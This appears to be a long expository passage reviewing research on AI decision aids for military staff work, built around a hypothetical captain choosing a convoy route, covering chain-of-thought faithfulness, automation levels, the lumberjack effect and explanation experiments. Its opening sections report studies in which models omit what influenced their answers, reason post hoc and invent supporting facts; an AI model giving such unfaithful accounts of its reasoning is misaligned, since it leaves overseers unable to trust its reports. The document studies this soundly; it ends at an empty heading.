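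Besides the reasoning, the visible answer often leaves out what influenced it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. In 55.4 percent of them, the thinking text mentioned the hint and the visible answer did not, while the reverse happened in only 0.5 percent. The first figure ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 percent across models and also varied widely by hint. Models usually acknowledged a professor's opinion in the visible answer, but when the hint was the model's own earlier answer, 72.2 percent of cases mentioned it only in the thinking text. In a long conversation, an assistant's first recommendation can therefore influence its third without any sign in the reply. Young counted keywords, a crude method, and *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study,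 treats such counts as indicating the direction and approximate size of the gap rather than its exact value.

Whether the reasoning affects the answer seems to depend on how hard the question is. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained simple classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity just before it began to reason. On most tasks the classifiers scored above 0.9 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer at most 20 percent of the time.

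They also pushed the models' internal activity toward the wrong answer. When this worked, the models sometimes made up facts to support that answer. One explained its answer to a sports question by stating that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. On logical deduction, by contrast, the classifiers scored only 0.69 to 0.88, and writing out the reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 65 to 90 percent.

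These were small models, but *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger ones. They settled on an answer early when a question needed only recall, and reasoned genuinely through hard, multi-step questions. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) located the point at which a model's answer becomes stable. This often happens in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Cutting off the remaining steps shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of performance.

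Choosing among three roads, one damaged, one under attack and one with no reports, is probably easy for a current model, so its written analysis may have had little effect on the choice. Scheduling 12 convoys over two roads would be much harder without written reasoning. The same research further weakens the switch-off test, because a model that has already chosen Route B can omit the recommendation and still select facts that favor that route.

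The experiment closest to the captain's request comes from finance. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models match a client to one of 13 advisors and name the three most influential of 18 facts about the client. They then changed each fact to see whether the recommendation changed. They also kept each fact while hiding the other 17 to see whether the recommendation stayed the same. In 57.6 percent of answers, changing an unnamed fact affected the recommendation more than changing at least one of the named facts.

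That figure sounds worse than it is, because it compares the strongest of 15 unnamed facts with the weakest of three named ones, and each score comes from no more than three trials. In a second task, where usually at most one relevant factor could go unnamed, the rate was 25.8 percent. Across all answers, the facts that models named most often tended to matter most. More reasoning effort also reduced omissions. On the second measure, GPT-5.4 left out a stronger fact in 76 percent of answers without reasoning and 40 percent at the highest reasoning setting.

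Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for reading the explanation. They had 18 models answer questions about, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer about a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

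gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. The models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 percent, which were larger than the gains from explanations written by stronger outside models. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car hit four men by citing a principle of not intervening, then chose to intervene when the pedestrians' sexes were reversed.

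The captain can therefore use the four sentences as a rough guide to how the assistant would treat similar reports, but not as a record of how it arrived at Route B. Asking it directly may not help much. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes a clinician who asks a chat assistant what would change its advice about a patient with chest pain. The chat assistant names a normal blood test and a less worrying heart tracing, but when she asks about the blood test alone, it says the answer depends on the overall picture. The captain would learn more by deleting the drone reports, repeating the original question several times and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

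### Telling one stage's errors from another's

Suppose the assistant's acquisition, analysis and decision are each right 95 percent of the time, and that errors in the three stages are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. About 14 answers in 100 then contain an error in at least one stage, and nearly all of those contain an error in only one. If the captain checked the facts perfectly, the share of fully sound answers would rise only to about 90 percent, because the analysis and decision would remain unchecked.

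If the convoy finds Route B flooded, the text would not show her which stage had failed, because an error at any of three stages could produce the same six sentences. The assistant may have missed a line about flooding in the weather report, which is an acquisition error. It may have treated the absence of reports as evidence of a clear road, which is an analysis error. Or it may have noticed the risk and given it too little weight, which is a decision error.

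Real errors are also not independent, because a mistake in an early step carries into later ones. *DeFA* (2026) traces one such failure in an agent's log. The agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, compared two rankings at step 16 and reported the resulting count at step 19. The decisive error was in the comparison, but someone who saw only the final count would have had no reason to suspect the comparison rather than the table.

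A good outcome doesn't show that every stage worked, either. The convoy may arrive safely even if the assistant misjudged the bridge. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that in clinical decision support, correct answers often came with less faithful reasons than incorrect ones.

The faulty step is hard to find even with a complete log. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that an agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps and fail because of a single early decision. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) presents a method that follows dependencies between steps. Its best configurations found the decisive step in 46.0 percent of automatically generated cases and 29.1 percent of harder, hand-made ones. On another benchmark, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports 28 to 31 percent for a structured method and 2 to 4 percent for a language model that only read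 the log. Those tests used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, so newer models may do better, and six sentences are far easier to search than 100 steps. But the captain has only the finished prose, without the record of every step that these methods used.

A human staff passes this test more easily because different people do the work. If the engineers misjudged the bridge, the error is in an estimate that carries their name and was written before anyone chose a route. An assistant could come closer to passing if it gave its facts, assessment and recommendation in separate replies and an officer approved each one before the next began. Any error would still come from the same model, but the officer could catch it before later stages built on it.

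### What counts as action when the product is a document

In aviation, action usually changes what an aircraft does, but staff work ends in a document. It is therefore unclear whether the assistant automates the fourth stage when it writes the order or only when it sends it. The 2000 definition supports both readings. It describes action automation as replacing the human's hand or voice, and the assistant has saved the captain from typing half a page in the Army's format. But it also describes the stage as carrying out the choice, and a draft on her screen does not move any trucks.

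Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, call the fourth stage "action specification." Under that name, the draft order counts as automated action because it specifies what the drivers are to do, whereas under the original name an agent automates the stage only if it sends the order. The new name fits office work better, but it obscures the difference between a draft awaiting a signature and an order already sent.

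Recording drafting and release separately is clearer for a staff assistant. In the basic convoy case, drafting is almost fully automatic and release is fully manual. If the assistant can send the order after the captain approves it, drafting stays the same and release rises to level 5. Drafting goes beyond execution, however, because the assistant also chose the checkpoints and the order of march. A draft can also have effects before its release if another section sees it and starts positioning fuel along Route B.

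### Complete automation for untrained users

In a commentary, Pak and colleagues argue that generative AI automates all four stages at once and gives users complete answers to cognitive tasks. Engineers found the classic effects of automation in trained operators working in bounded domains. One of these is the "lumberjack effect," in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Generative AI serves nearly a billion people who have no training in it and can ask it about anything. Pak and colleagues call it an open question whether the classic effects persist, intensify or change without trained operators or bounded domains, and they set out research questions.

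A staff officer falls between their two kinds of user. The captain is a trained logistician who can recognize an impossible march table, but that training doesn't cover the machine, whereas pilots and controllers are trained on theirs as part of learning their jobs. Many GenAI.mil users probably got less practice than the war-game students, who had two hours. The department also has too many users to select and certify each one, as an airline does with its pilots.

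Her domain is bounded in some ways. The question has three possible roads, the order has a fixed format, and doctrine sets out the planning steps. But the chat window has no such limits, and she can next ask it about medical evacuation or the law of armed conflict.

The captain can leave her own field without changing the subject. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes companies that use generative AI to predict what experts in other fields would have said, based on their past work. Similarly, the second sentence of the convoy answer gives an engineering judgment about a bridge without consulting an engineer. The captain is a trained operator when she checks the departure time but an untrained user when she reads about the bridge. Results from trained operators are therefore most likely to apply to her when she knows the assistant's common faults and asks only about supply and transport.

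## The predicted cost of moving from analysis to recommendation

Human factors researchers would expect the captain to decide faster while the assistant worked, but cope less well when it failed, if it recommended a road as well as assessing all three. They expect the largest loss in ability to cope at the boundary between analysis and decision, which the convoy answer has crossed by its fifth sentence at the latest.

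### Ranking systems by degree of automation

To test the prediction across many experiments, researchers need to know which of two systems is more automated. Neither the ten-level scale nor the four-stage model ranks whole systems, so researchers combined them into a rank ordering called degree of automation. They postulated that, other things being equal, a system is more automated if it has a higher level of automation, automates a later stage, or combines higher levels with more automated stages.

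These rules rank most versions of the convoy assistant. A version that recommends a single route ranks above one that offers a short list, because both work at the decision stage and the recommendation is at a higher level of automation. A version that writes all six sentences ranks above one that stops after the third, because it does the same analysis and also decides. The ranks give only an order, so they do not show whether the step from a short list to a recommendation is larger or smaller than the step from assessment to a short list.

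The rules cannot rank two systems when one has a higher level at an earlier stage and the other has a lower level at a later stage. Suppose one assistant merges all twelve reports into a finished risk estimate for each road but never proposes a route. Another leaves the reports to the captain and lists two routes worth considering. The first does far more analysis, but only the second helps choose a route. Ranking them would require a common unit for stages and levels, and the researchers who proposed the postulates had no confidence that anyone could construct one.

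None of the experiments they analyzed involved such a comparison, but a headquarters could easily face one. A commander who bans recommendations and asks for more thorough assessments instead lowers automation at one stage and raises it at another. The postulates cannot show whether the staff then has more automation or less.

Realistic work can be hard to rank by level of automation even without this conflict. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes a 1998 experiment in a nuclear control room simulator. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six realistic scenarios and classified how much automation each involved. Jamieson and his colleague later tried to reproduce the classifications from records of how often and how long the plant's automatic devices acted, and how often operators took over from them by hand. Different ways of counting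 gave conflicting results, and almost any classification of a scenario was possible.

### Eighteen experiments turned into ranks

The main evidence for the prediction is a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes the meta-analysis, which three of them wrote with another colleague. The predicted trade-off is called the lumberjack effect because higher trees fall harder.

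The 2014 team searched for experiments since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation, and found 18. Few reported effect sizes, so the team could not average them as a meta-analysis normally does, and used ranks instead. Within each experiment, it ranked the systems by degree of automation, with unaided work at 0, and then ranked their results from worst to best. Two systems shared a performance rank unless the difference between their results was statistically significant.

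The team then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from 1, when they agree completely, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose an experiment compares three systems with automation ranks of 1, 2 and 3. The most automated system gives significantly better performance than the other two, which do not differ significantly, so the performance ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3.

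Three systems make three pairs. In two of them, the more automated system also performs better, and in the third the systems tie on performance. No pair runs the other way. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the square root of the pairs that differ in automation times the pairs that differ in performance:

tau = (2 − 0) ÷ √(3 × 2) = 2 ÷ 2.45 = .82

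The result would be .82 whether the most automated system halved the operators' errors or cut them by a tenth, as long as the difference was statistically significant. If six participants are too few to show a real difference, the method also treats all the systems as tied and scores the experiment as zero, so an inconclusive experiment counts as evidence of no relation.

Finally, the team averaged the taus, with equal weight for each experiment.

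| Measure | Experiments with data | Mean tau | Experiments in the predicted direction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .51 | 12 | below .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 5 | .03 |
| Workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 | .049 |

The p value is the probability of a mean at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if automation made no difference. The benefit in routine performance is therefore well supported. The other three results are much weaker, and about half the experiments for each showed no effect or the opposite effect. Two experiments found that more automation improved situation awareness, and two found that it increased workload.

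Return-to-manual performance here covers only cases where the automation broke down completely after a period of reliable service and the operators had to do the task by hand. When operators followed wrong advice or missed a problem that the automation had not flagged, the team counted this under situation awareness, as a sign that the operators had not realized the automation was wrong. The table therefore has no separate line for performance with wrong advice.

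### The experiments that crossed the boundary

The team next looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger or weaker. The boundary between analysis and decision seemed to matter, but whether participants were students or experts did not, nor did the number of tasks they had to do at once. In the six experiments that compared systems on both sides of the boundary, the mean tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance.

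The proposed explanation comes from memory research, which has found that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. An operator who chooses each action keeps a more up-to-date understanding of the system and can take over more easily. On this account, the captain would learn more of the road network by picking routes than by approving them.

Three of the six experiments had tasks close to staff work. Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave people an air-defense task in which they identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some had an aid that reported the target's status, and others had one that recommended what to do. Wrong recommendations hurt performance more than wrong status reports did.

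Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied 27 pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no display, nine had a display of the icing's state, and nine had a display of commands for responding to it. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots who had them did worse than those who had none, and the drop was largest for pilots following commands and for unfamiliar kinds of icing.

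Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used the task closest to headquarters work. Their 18 participants had to match enemy targets with friendly units that could fire on them. One aid only organized the information, and three others gave different amounts of decision support. Reliable automation of every kind made decisions faster. In the more reliable of two conditions, wrong advice from any of the three decision aids reduced accuracy more than wrong output from the information aid. In the less reliable condition, both kinds of aid reduced accuracy when they were wrong. People may have checked a frequently wrong aid more carefully whatever its type, which would explain why the difference between information and decision aids mattered more when the aid was usually right.

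The other three experiments are Cummings and Mitchell (2007), on controlling several unmanned aircraft, and two by overlapping teams, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012). The 2014 table gives these taus for all six, with a dash where it has no value:

| Experiment | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
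| Crocoll and Coury | .71 | – | – |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – | 0 |
| Manzey and colleagues | .91 | −.82 | −.71 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rovira and colleagues | .84 | – | – |
| Sarter and Schroeder | 1 | – | – |

Only two of the six experiments supply return-to-manual data. Their values average −.91, which matches the published −.90 except for rounding. (The six routine values average .74, slightly more than the published .68, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The −.90 for the boundary therefore depends on two experiments, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both, as well as the meta-analysis. The other seven experiments with return-to-manual data average only −.17.

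It is unclear whether both drops occurred at the boundary. Manzey and colleagues reported return-to-manual problems for the most highly automated of their three aids, so performance may have dropped one stage later, when the machine also took over the action. A tau calculated across all the conditions cannot identify the step at which performance dropped.

The three experiments closest to staff work do not contribute to the −.90. They tested wrong advice rather than a breakdown, and the table gives no situation awareness values for them either. This is hard to reconcile with the later account by Wickens and colleagues, who write that every experiment in the meta-analysis measured either situation awareness or performance when the automation failed. In one respect, the case against recommendations is stronger than the −.90 suggests, because separate experiments with different tasks found that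 wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information. The average does not include those findings, which come from reading the experiments individually.

### Professionals in realistic work

Jamieson and Skraaning object that the 18 experiments are a poor guide to skilled work. Fourteen used students, mostly doing laboratory tasks that they could learn in a few hours. The other four used military personnel, air traffic controllers or pilots, and the predicted pattern almost disappears in those four.

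For routine performance, tau is 1 for Sarter and Schroeder's pilots, but 0 for both Cummings and Mitchell's military participants and Metzger and Parasuraman's air traffic controllers (2005). It is −.82 for the Air Force personnel who planned routes for unmanned aircraft in Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009), meaning more automation made their routine performance worse. The four studies average .05, compared with .66 for the student experiments. None of the four shows a loss of situation awareness.

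These four studies, though, provide almost no data on performance when automation fails. Only the one with air traffic controllers has a return-to-manual value, and it is 0. The studies were also small. Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three in each condition. Cummings and Mitchell found worse performance at a high level of automation, but the p value was .07, so the ranking method records no effect. The controllers tended to perform better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the p value was .14, so this result was also recorded as 0. The four experiments therefore leave the prediction largely untested among professionals, rather than showing that it fails for them.

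Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes from nuclear control room simulators. In a 2009 study at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research program in Norway, operators dealt with system failures while automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched performance scores, video, simulator logs and interviews for moments when the operators had lost track of the plant. They narrowed these to 17 probable cases, which experts then examined. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

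Two other experiments, both from 2002, varied how much of an operating procedure the computer carried out. In the first, at a simulator of the French utility EDF, more automation made routine performance more efficient (p < .014) but had no effect on failure performance, workload or situation awareness. Automation appears to have helped without doing harm, but the participants worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the computerized procedures. Most were engineers, although the table comparing this experiment with others lists them as licensed operators.

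Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report the other procedure experiment, which used licensed crews and a full-plant simulator. Eight three-person crews each worked through four scenarios, one with manual procedures and three with increasing degrees of automation. A scenario began with a test of the pressure-relief system, in which 16 small pilot valves had to open and close. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open.

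A second disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown then brought the pressure relief system back into use, with the same valve still faulty. Each time, the crew had to close a separate block valve quickly to stop the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant. Some crews never found this solution, and others found it late or had to work it out again in the next scenario.

If the lumberjack effect applied, crews with more automation should have handled the valve worse and known less about the plant. In the experiment, the degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload, and situation awareness increased with more automation. The overall difference in awareness was borderline significant (p = .05), while a test for a steady upward trend gave p = .01.

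### Five objections and the answers to them

Wickens and colleagues welcomed an experiment with professionals but denied that it was a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Their first objection was that the faulty valve was part of the plant, not part of the automation under study. That automation was the computerized procedure system, which had neither shut down nor given wrong advice. Better automation of a procedure may well help a crew manage a fault in the plant, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails.

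This objection is strong, but the distinction is less clear than it seems. The procedure system signaled the valves to close, but one stayed open, so the conditions for the next step were not met and the system could not continue. The operators therefore lost some of their automated support partway through. One commentator who accepted the other four objections rejected this one, arguing that many real automation failures look like this.

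Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator may know that the state of a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed. A crew could also have worked out what had been happening by the time they gave the ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning developed the questionnaire as a less intrusive substitute for stopping the simulator to ask questions. They argue that the fault recurred so often that operators had to keep it in mind throughout. That is a reasonable defense of the operators' memory, but ratings of importance still don't measure what they knew when the valve failed.

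The operators' opinions fit the lumberjack effect better. They reported more difficulty following the procedure and staying involved when there was more automation. Wickens and colleagues think the experimenters gave these answers too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the model makes no predictions about opinions, and that the opinions could also reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system. Both positions are defensible, and the ratings are best treated as a reason to repeat the experiment with a better test of awareness.

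The fourth objection was that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded with a larger analysis that added two scenarios from the same series. They calculated that it had a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. The differences in response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = .78 and .70). The analysis could still have missed a small effect, but it considerably weakens the objection about sample size.

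Finally, Wickens and colleagues correctly pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine and failure performance. This limits the title's claim about trade-offs, but it matters less for the prediction that more automation makes people worse at handling failures, which an experiment can test without measuring routine performance.

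These points reflect a disagreement about what kind of claim the lumberjack effect is. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction, so a well-made experiment that finds no effect counts heavily against it. Its defenders treat it as a statement about probability, noting that operators often catch automation failures and that display design, competing tasks and training all change the odds.

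The defenders also cite accidents. More than half of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron compiled in 2019 involved pilots who had lost track of the situation, which shows that the problem affects experienced professionals outside the laboratory. But the list leaves out flights on which crews recovered and does not compare aircraft with different degrees of automation, so it cannot show that the risk rises at the boundary between analysis and decision.

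### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the valve grew into a wider exchange, which Skraaning and Jamieson opened with *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023). The paper argues that researchers had defined failure too narrowly or too broadly to test their predictions fairly. The narrow definition covers only malfunctions and stoppages, while the broadest covers anything automation does that its user did not expect, so almost any bad outcome can count in favor of the theory. A journal then published fifteen commentaries in 2024.

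Skraaning and Jamieson propose sorting failures by how they arise. An elementary failure is the loss or malfunction of an automated function, such as when software or an instrument breaks. In a systemic failure, each part may work as designed while the system as a whole fails, for example because a bad sensor gives the automation wrong data or because the automation was not built for the conditions. In a breakdown of interaction, operators cannot tell what the automation is doing or what mode it is in. Skraaning and Jamieson group other problems, such as poor training and heavy workload, under human and organizational causes.

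Defenders of the lumberjack effect have not always defined automation failure narrowly either. Slides about the effect from a National Academies presentation list three kinds: hardware faults, software faults, and automation that does not perform as the human expects. One example of a hardware fault is a stuck hydraulic valve. Unlike the relief valve in the power plant, that valve might be part of the automation itself, but a crew facing either one would have trouble telling the difference.

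Others in the exchange wanted a wider view. Cooke places failures in a system of several people and machines, and asks how the whole system responds. This approach suits a headquarters, where a transport officer who knows the road could still catch the captain's mistake. It also makes experiments much harder to design, because the outcome depends on everyone involved.

The most useful finding for a staff assistant is that researchers test a narrow range of failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and sorted 93 failure events into the proposed categories. Most of the studies used the same few situations, in which the car entered an unexpected mode or the driver suddenly had to take over. Only two used a systemic failure. None of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual practice as representative of real work.

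Another commentator criticized experiments, including his own, for making automation fail on a fixed share of trials in random order. Participants can then learn only how often the machine fails. In his observations of aviation and defense, reliability depended on circumstances, and experienced people learned to anticipate when they would have to step in. Similarly, an officer might learn that her language-model assistant is good at summarizing reports but poor at judging roads that no report mentions. She could not learn this in an experiment with random errors.

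### An outage and a wrong answer

Suppose the headquarters network goes down at 0400, an hour before the convoy leaves. The captain knows at once that she has no assistant. If she has copies of the twelve reports, she can read them and choose a road herself. Return-to-manual studies measured whether someone in her position can still do this in time. She would have to return to manual work only if every available model were out of reach. If only one model on GenAI.mil stopped working, she could put the same question to another.

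Suppose the assistant stays available but has missed a line in the weather report about flooding on Route B. Its answer is as fluent as usual and ends with a finished order. The captain has no sign that she needs to take over, so her skill at planning routes by hand doesn't help until she becomes suspicious. Neither the return-to-manual tau of −.34 nor the −.90 for the boundary describes this case.

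The wrong-advice trials of Sarter and Schroeder and of Rovira and colleagues are a much closer match. They support the prediction that a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong assessment, although an unreliable information aid also did harm. If the assistant misjudges the bridge in its second sentence, removing the recommendation from its fifth doesn't correct the mistake. Rovira and colleagues' result also suggests that the boundary between analysis and recommendation could matter more as assistants improve. Their aids were wrong often enough for participants to expect errors, whereas the captain may see dozens of sound answers before a bad one.

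The nuclear experiment corresponds to another case, in which the assistant reads every report correctly and recommends Route B, but a bridge on that route collapses after the convoy has left. The captain has to find another route, perhaps with the assistant's help, just as the crews had to deal with a stuck valve while their procedure system was still running. The nuclear experiment found no evidence that more automation would make her worse at this, but a single experiment with a disputed measure of awareness is not much reassurance.

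All these experiments could measure the effect of a recommendation because some participants worked without one. An officer whose assistant recommends something in every answer has no such comparison, and a headquarters cannot get one by switching the assistant off for a shift. That would test whether officers can still plan a convoy by hand, but not whether they would have noticed the flood on Route B.

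## Experiments that vary how much a language model does

Testing the boundary between analysis and decision with language models requires two groups to do the same task with the same model, with only one group getting a recommendation. Few researchers have made this comparison. Two experiments come close, one on fact-checking and one on word puzzles, but both recruited members of the public. The nearest experiments with professionals, who were airline pilots and trauma clinicians, used other kinds of software. Nobody appears to have compared a recommendation with a finished draft, the step from the fifth to the sixth sentence of the convoy answer.

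### Sources, arguments and verdicts

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested the widest range of support. They asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players write statements to fool other players. They split the workers into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, the third a verdict with a short explanation from ChatGPT, the fourth ChatGPT's arguments for both answers, and the fifth both the paragraphs and the verdict.

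| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% | – |
| Verdict with explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Paragraphs and verdict | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The accuracy columns divide the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, even for people who never saw the verdict. People who saw only the verdict and its explanation did very well when it was right and worse than guessing when it was wrong, roughly as the lumberjack effect predicts. Their overall accuracy was 74 percent, compared with 73 percent for people who read the paragraphs, and they took less than half as long.

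Whether a verdict is worth having depends on how often it is right. Let p be the share of right verdicts, and assume people react to them as they did in this experiment. They then do equally well with the verdict and with the paragraphs when

87p + 35(1 − p) = 79p + 54(1 − p)

This gives p = 19/27, or about 70 percent. ChatGPT, running on the long-obsolete GPT-3.5, gave correct verdicts 78 percent of the time. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, people would score about 84 percent with the verdict and 78 percent with the paragraphs. Better models therefore strengthen the case for recommending, at least in terms of average accuracy. The case for withholding a recommendation depends on how much harm the remaining errors do, and sending a convoy down a flooded road does far more harm than misjudging a trivia claim.

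The experiment doesn't cleanly test the boundary, because the group that was given the verdict no longer had the sources. A more informative comparison is between the group that had both and the group that had only the source paragraphs. Adding the verdict lowered accuracy from 54 to 43 percent on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, even though people still had the sources and took slightly longer. Si and colleagues report no significance test for this drop, and with 16 people in each group it could be chance.

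The arguments for both answers sometimes contained a recommendation too. In several cases, ChatGPT wrote that a claim was true when it was supposed to argue that the claim was false. When participants in this group explained their decisions, 42 percent of the explanations cited the relative strength of the two arguments, and 27 percent cited both arguments supporting the same answer. ChatGPT also sometimes made up evidence for the wrong side. To defend a false claim about a baseball manager, it ranked him third in all-time wins instead of fifth. A captain who asks for the case for and against each route could therefore get a weak case for Route C that amounts to recommending Route B, or an advantage of Route C that no report mentions.

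*Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that when a model's own guess was wrong, people who saw its arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than people who did not. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Overall, the model alone scored 75 percent, compared with 73 percent for people with the arguments and 69 percent for people without them.

### When an explanation helps people catch errors

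Explanations produced a much better result in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people these questions along with predictions from a model that was right 60 percent of the time. People who saw only the prediction scored 48.5 percent, and those who also saw an expert's explanation scored 55.5 percent. People who saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5 percent, well above the model's own 60 percent. They also recovered from wrong predictions more often than any other group. The recovery rate was 27.5 percent for people with the prediction alone and 36.2 percent for those with the expert's explanation.

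The difference is most likely due to how much of the explanation readers could check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so people can check each step of an explanation against the text. The fact-checkers who saw only a verdict and an explanation had nothing to compare them with. When they rejected a wrong verdict, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself.

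The captain is like the LSAT group if she reads the answer with the twelve reports open beside it, and like the fact-checkers if she reads only the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) suggests that a good explanation makes people more likely to read only the answer. Participants could easily open the evidence for each claim, but they did so less often when they had a written explanation. They did go back to the evidence when the explanation seemed weak or flawed, which protects them much better against clumsy errors than against fluent ones.

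*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that language-model explanations made people follow the model's predictions more often but did not make them more accurate on average. The persuasiveness of the explanations also greatly affected how long people took to decide. An explanation is therefore not harmless analysis just because it appears before or beside the recommendation.

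### Testing the user's own hypothesis

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which the user names a possible answer and the machine supplies the evidence for and against it without recommending anything. If the captain said she was leaning toward Route C, the assistant would list the reports that support that choice and those that count against it. This still belongs to the analysis stage of the four-stage model, but the captain decides which options the machine analyzes.

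*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports the first controlled test of this approach, comparing it with a recommendation plus explanation and with an explanation alone. People using the hypothesis-driven version made more accurate decisions than people given recommendations and were less likely to follow wrong output, but slightly more likely to reject correct output. The evidence came from a statistical method, not a language model. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) adds that decisions in that test took no longer. Its own test changed the design so that users saw no evidence until they asked for it. This gives users more control, but a captain who asked only about Route C would never see the evidence on Route B.

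Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used text that GPT-4 had written in advance. They gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a given theme. The sets included misleading words, and the AI output was right 70 percent of the time. There were five groups. The first had no help, and the second had only a recommendation. The third had a recommendation with an explanation, and the fourth had a recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Everyone did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it.

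The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but people given only a recommendation averaged 28.9 seconds per decision, while those given only evidence averaged 48.5.

Benk and Miller also used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two cases apart from how much evidence they demand before saying yes. Let H be the share of real themes that a person detects, F the share of absent themes that the person wrongly accepts, and Z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

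sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Two officers might screen road reports for signs of an ambush. The first catches 84 percent of the real signs and raises a false alarm on 16 percent of the harmless reports, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. The second catches 69 percent and raises false alarms on 7 percent, which gives the same sensitivity but a criterion of 0.5. If half the reports contain real signs, the first officer is right 84 percent of the time and the second 81 percent, but the second misses about twice as many ambushes.

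In the experiment, recommendations lowered the criterion. The unaided group was cautious, with an estimated criterion of 1.16. A bare recommendation lowered this by 0.19, a recommendation with the exploration tool by 0.21, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not a statistically significant change.

The lower criterion moved people closer to an even balance of errors, because the unaided group was very reluctant to accept a theme. Benk and Miller therefore overstate the result when they call this shift a hidden bias. The difference between evidence alone and a bare recommendation is also only 0.10, with a standard error of 0.06 on each estimate. Adding an explanation to the recommendation made a larger difference of 0.15, so the text around a recommendation may affect people as much as the recommendation itself.

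### Pilots and trauma clinicians

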